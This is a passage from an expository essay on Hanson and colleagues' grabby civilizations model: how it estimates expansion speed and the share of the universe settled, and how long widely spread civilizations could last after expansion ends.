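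Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the timing of events in Earth's history, and the rate at which grabby civilizations appear by assuming that our own date is typical of when they originate. They infer the third, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations. Ignoring cosmic expansion, light from one that starts a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach us. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after we could first have seen it, but at 90 per cent of light speed it arrives only about 110 million years after. We are therefore unlikely to see fast expanders before they arrive, so the fact that we see none suggests that grabby civilizations expand quickly.

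On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and expand at more than half the speed of light. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. Even the largest would fill only about a twentieth of the volume that Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes could reach in an empty universe. If Hanson and colleagues are right, neighbours would stop our expansion long before the cosmic horizon did.

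The model also implies that we can expect even one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations becomes grabby, meaning that it begins to expand. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of expanding should therefore expect that no other civilization has existed in our galaxy before us.

The case for an early deadline is weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars are rarely habitable, because humanity's early appearance would then be less surprising. The speed estimate depends on expansion being easy to see, which Ivliev doubts. Hanson and colleagues accept that grabby civilizations might change their regions too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, Hanson and colleagues would expect slower expansion. They suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky.

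The model's most important assumption for permanence is that a region under grabby control stays that way for ever. The model does not explain why such civilizations never collapse, destroy themselves or lose interest, so it cannot be evidence that expansion makes a civilization permanent.

### When the frontier stops

Expansion is temporary. Even if nothing goes wrong, it has to end when a civilization meets its neighbours or runs out of galaxies it can reach. The state of being widely settled might last much longer. Bostrom expects a posthuman civilization to become more secure over time, partly because one spread over many planetary systems is harder to destroy.

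The outcome of expansion depends largely on how it happened. If one group launched every probe with the same goals, its colonies might behave like a singleton even though they were too far apart to take orders. If rival groups set out together, they might end with a fixed division of the stars or, if attackers had the advantage, with wars over what remained. Hanson's racers would leave thinly settled space that slower groups could fill. Choices made before the first launches could therefore matter more than anything the settlers decided later, because many of them could no longer reach one another.

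The settled condition would not last for ever either. While colonies remain in contact, survivors can resettle a dead neighbour's worlds. Once cosmic expansion has separated the groups of galaxies, each will have to survive alone on a fixed supply of matter and energy. If there were a million isolated groups, each with a constant chance of failing and an average life of a billion years, the last would fail after about 14 billion years on average. That is only about 14 times as long as a single group would last, because groups that failed could not be replaced.
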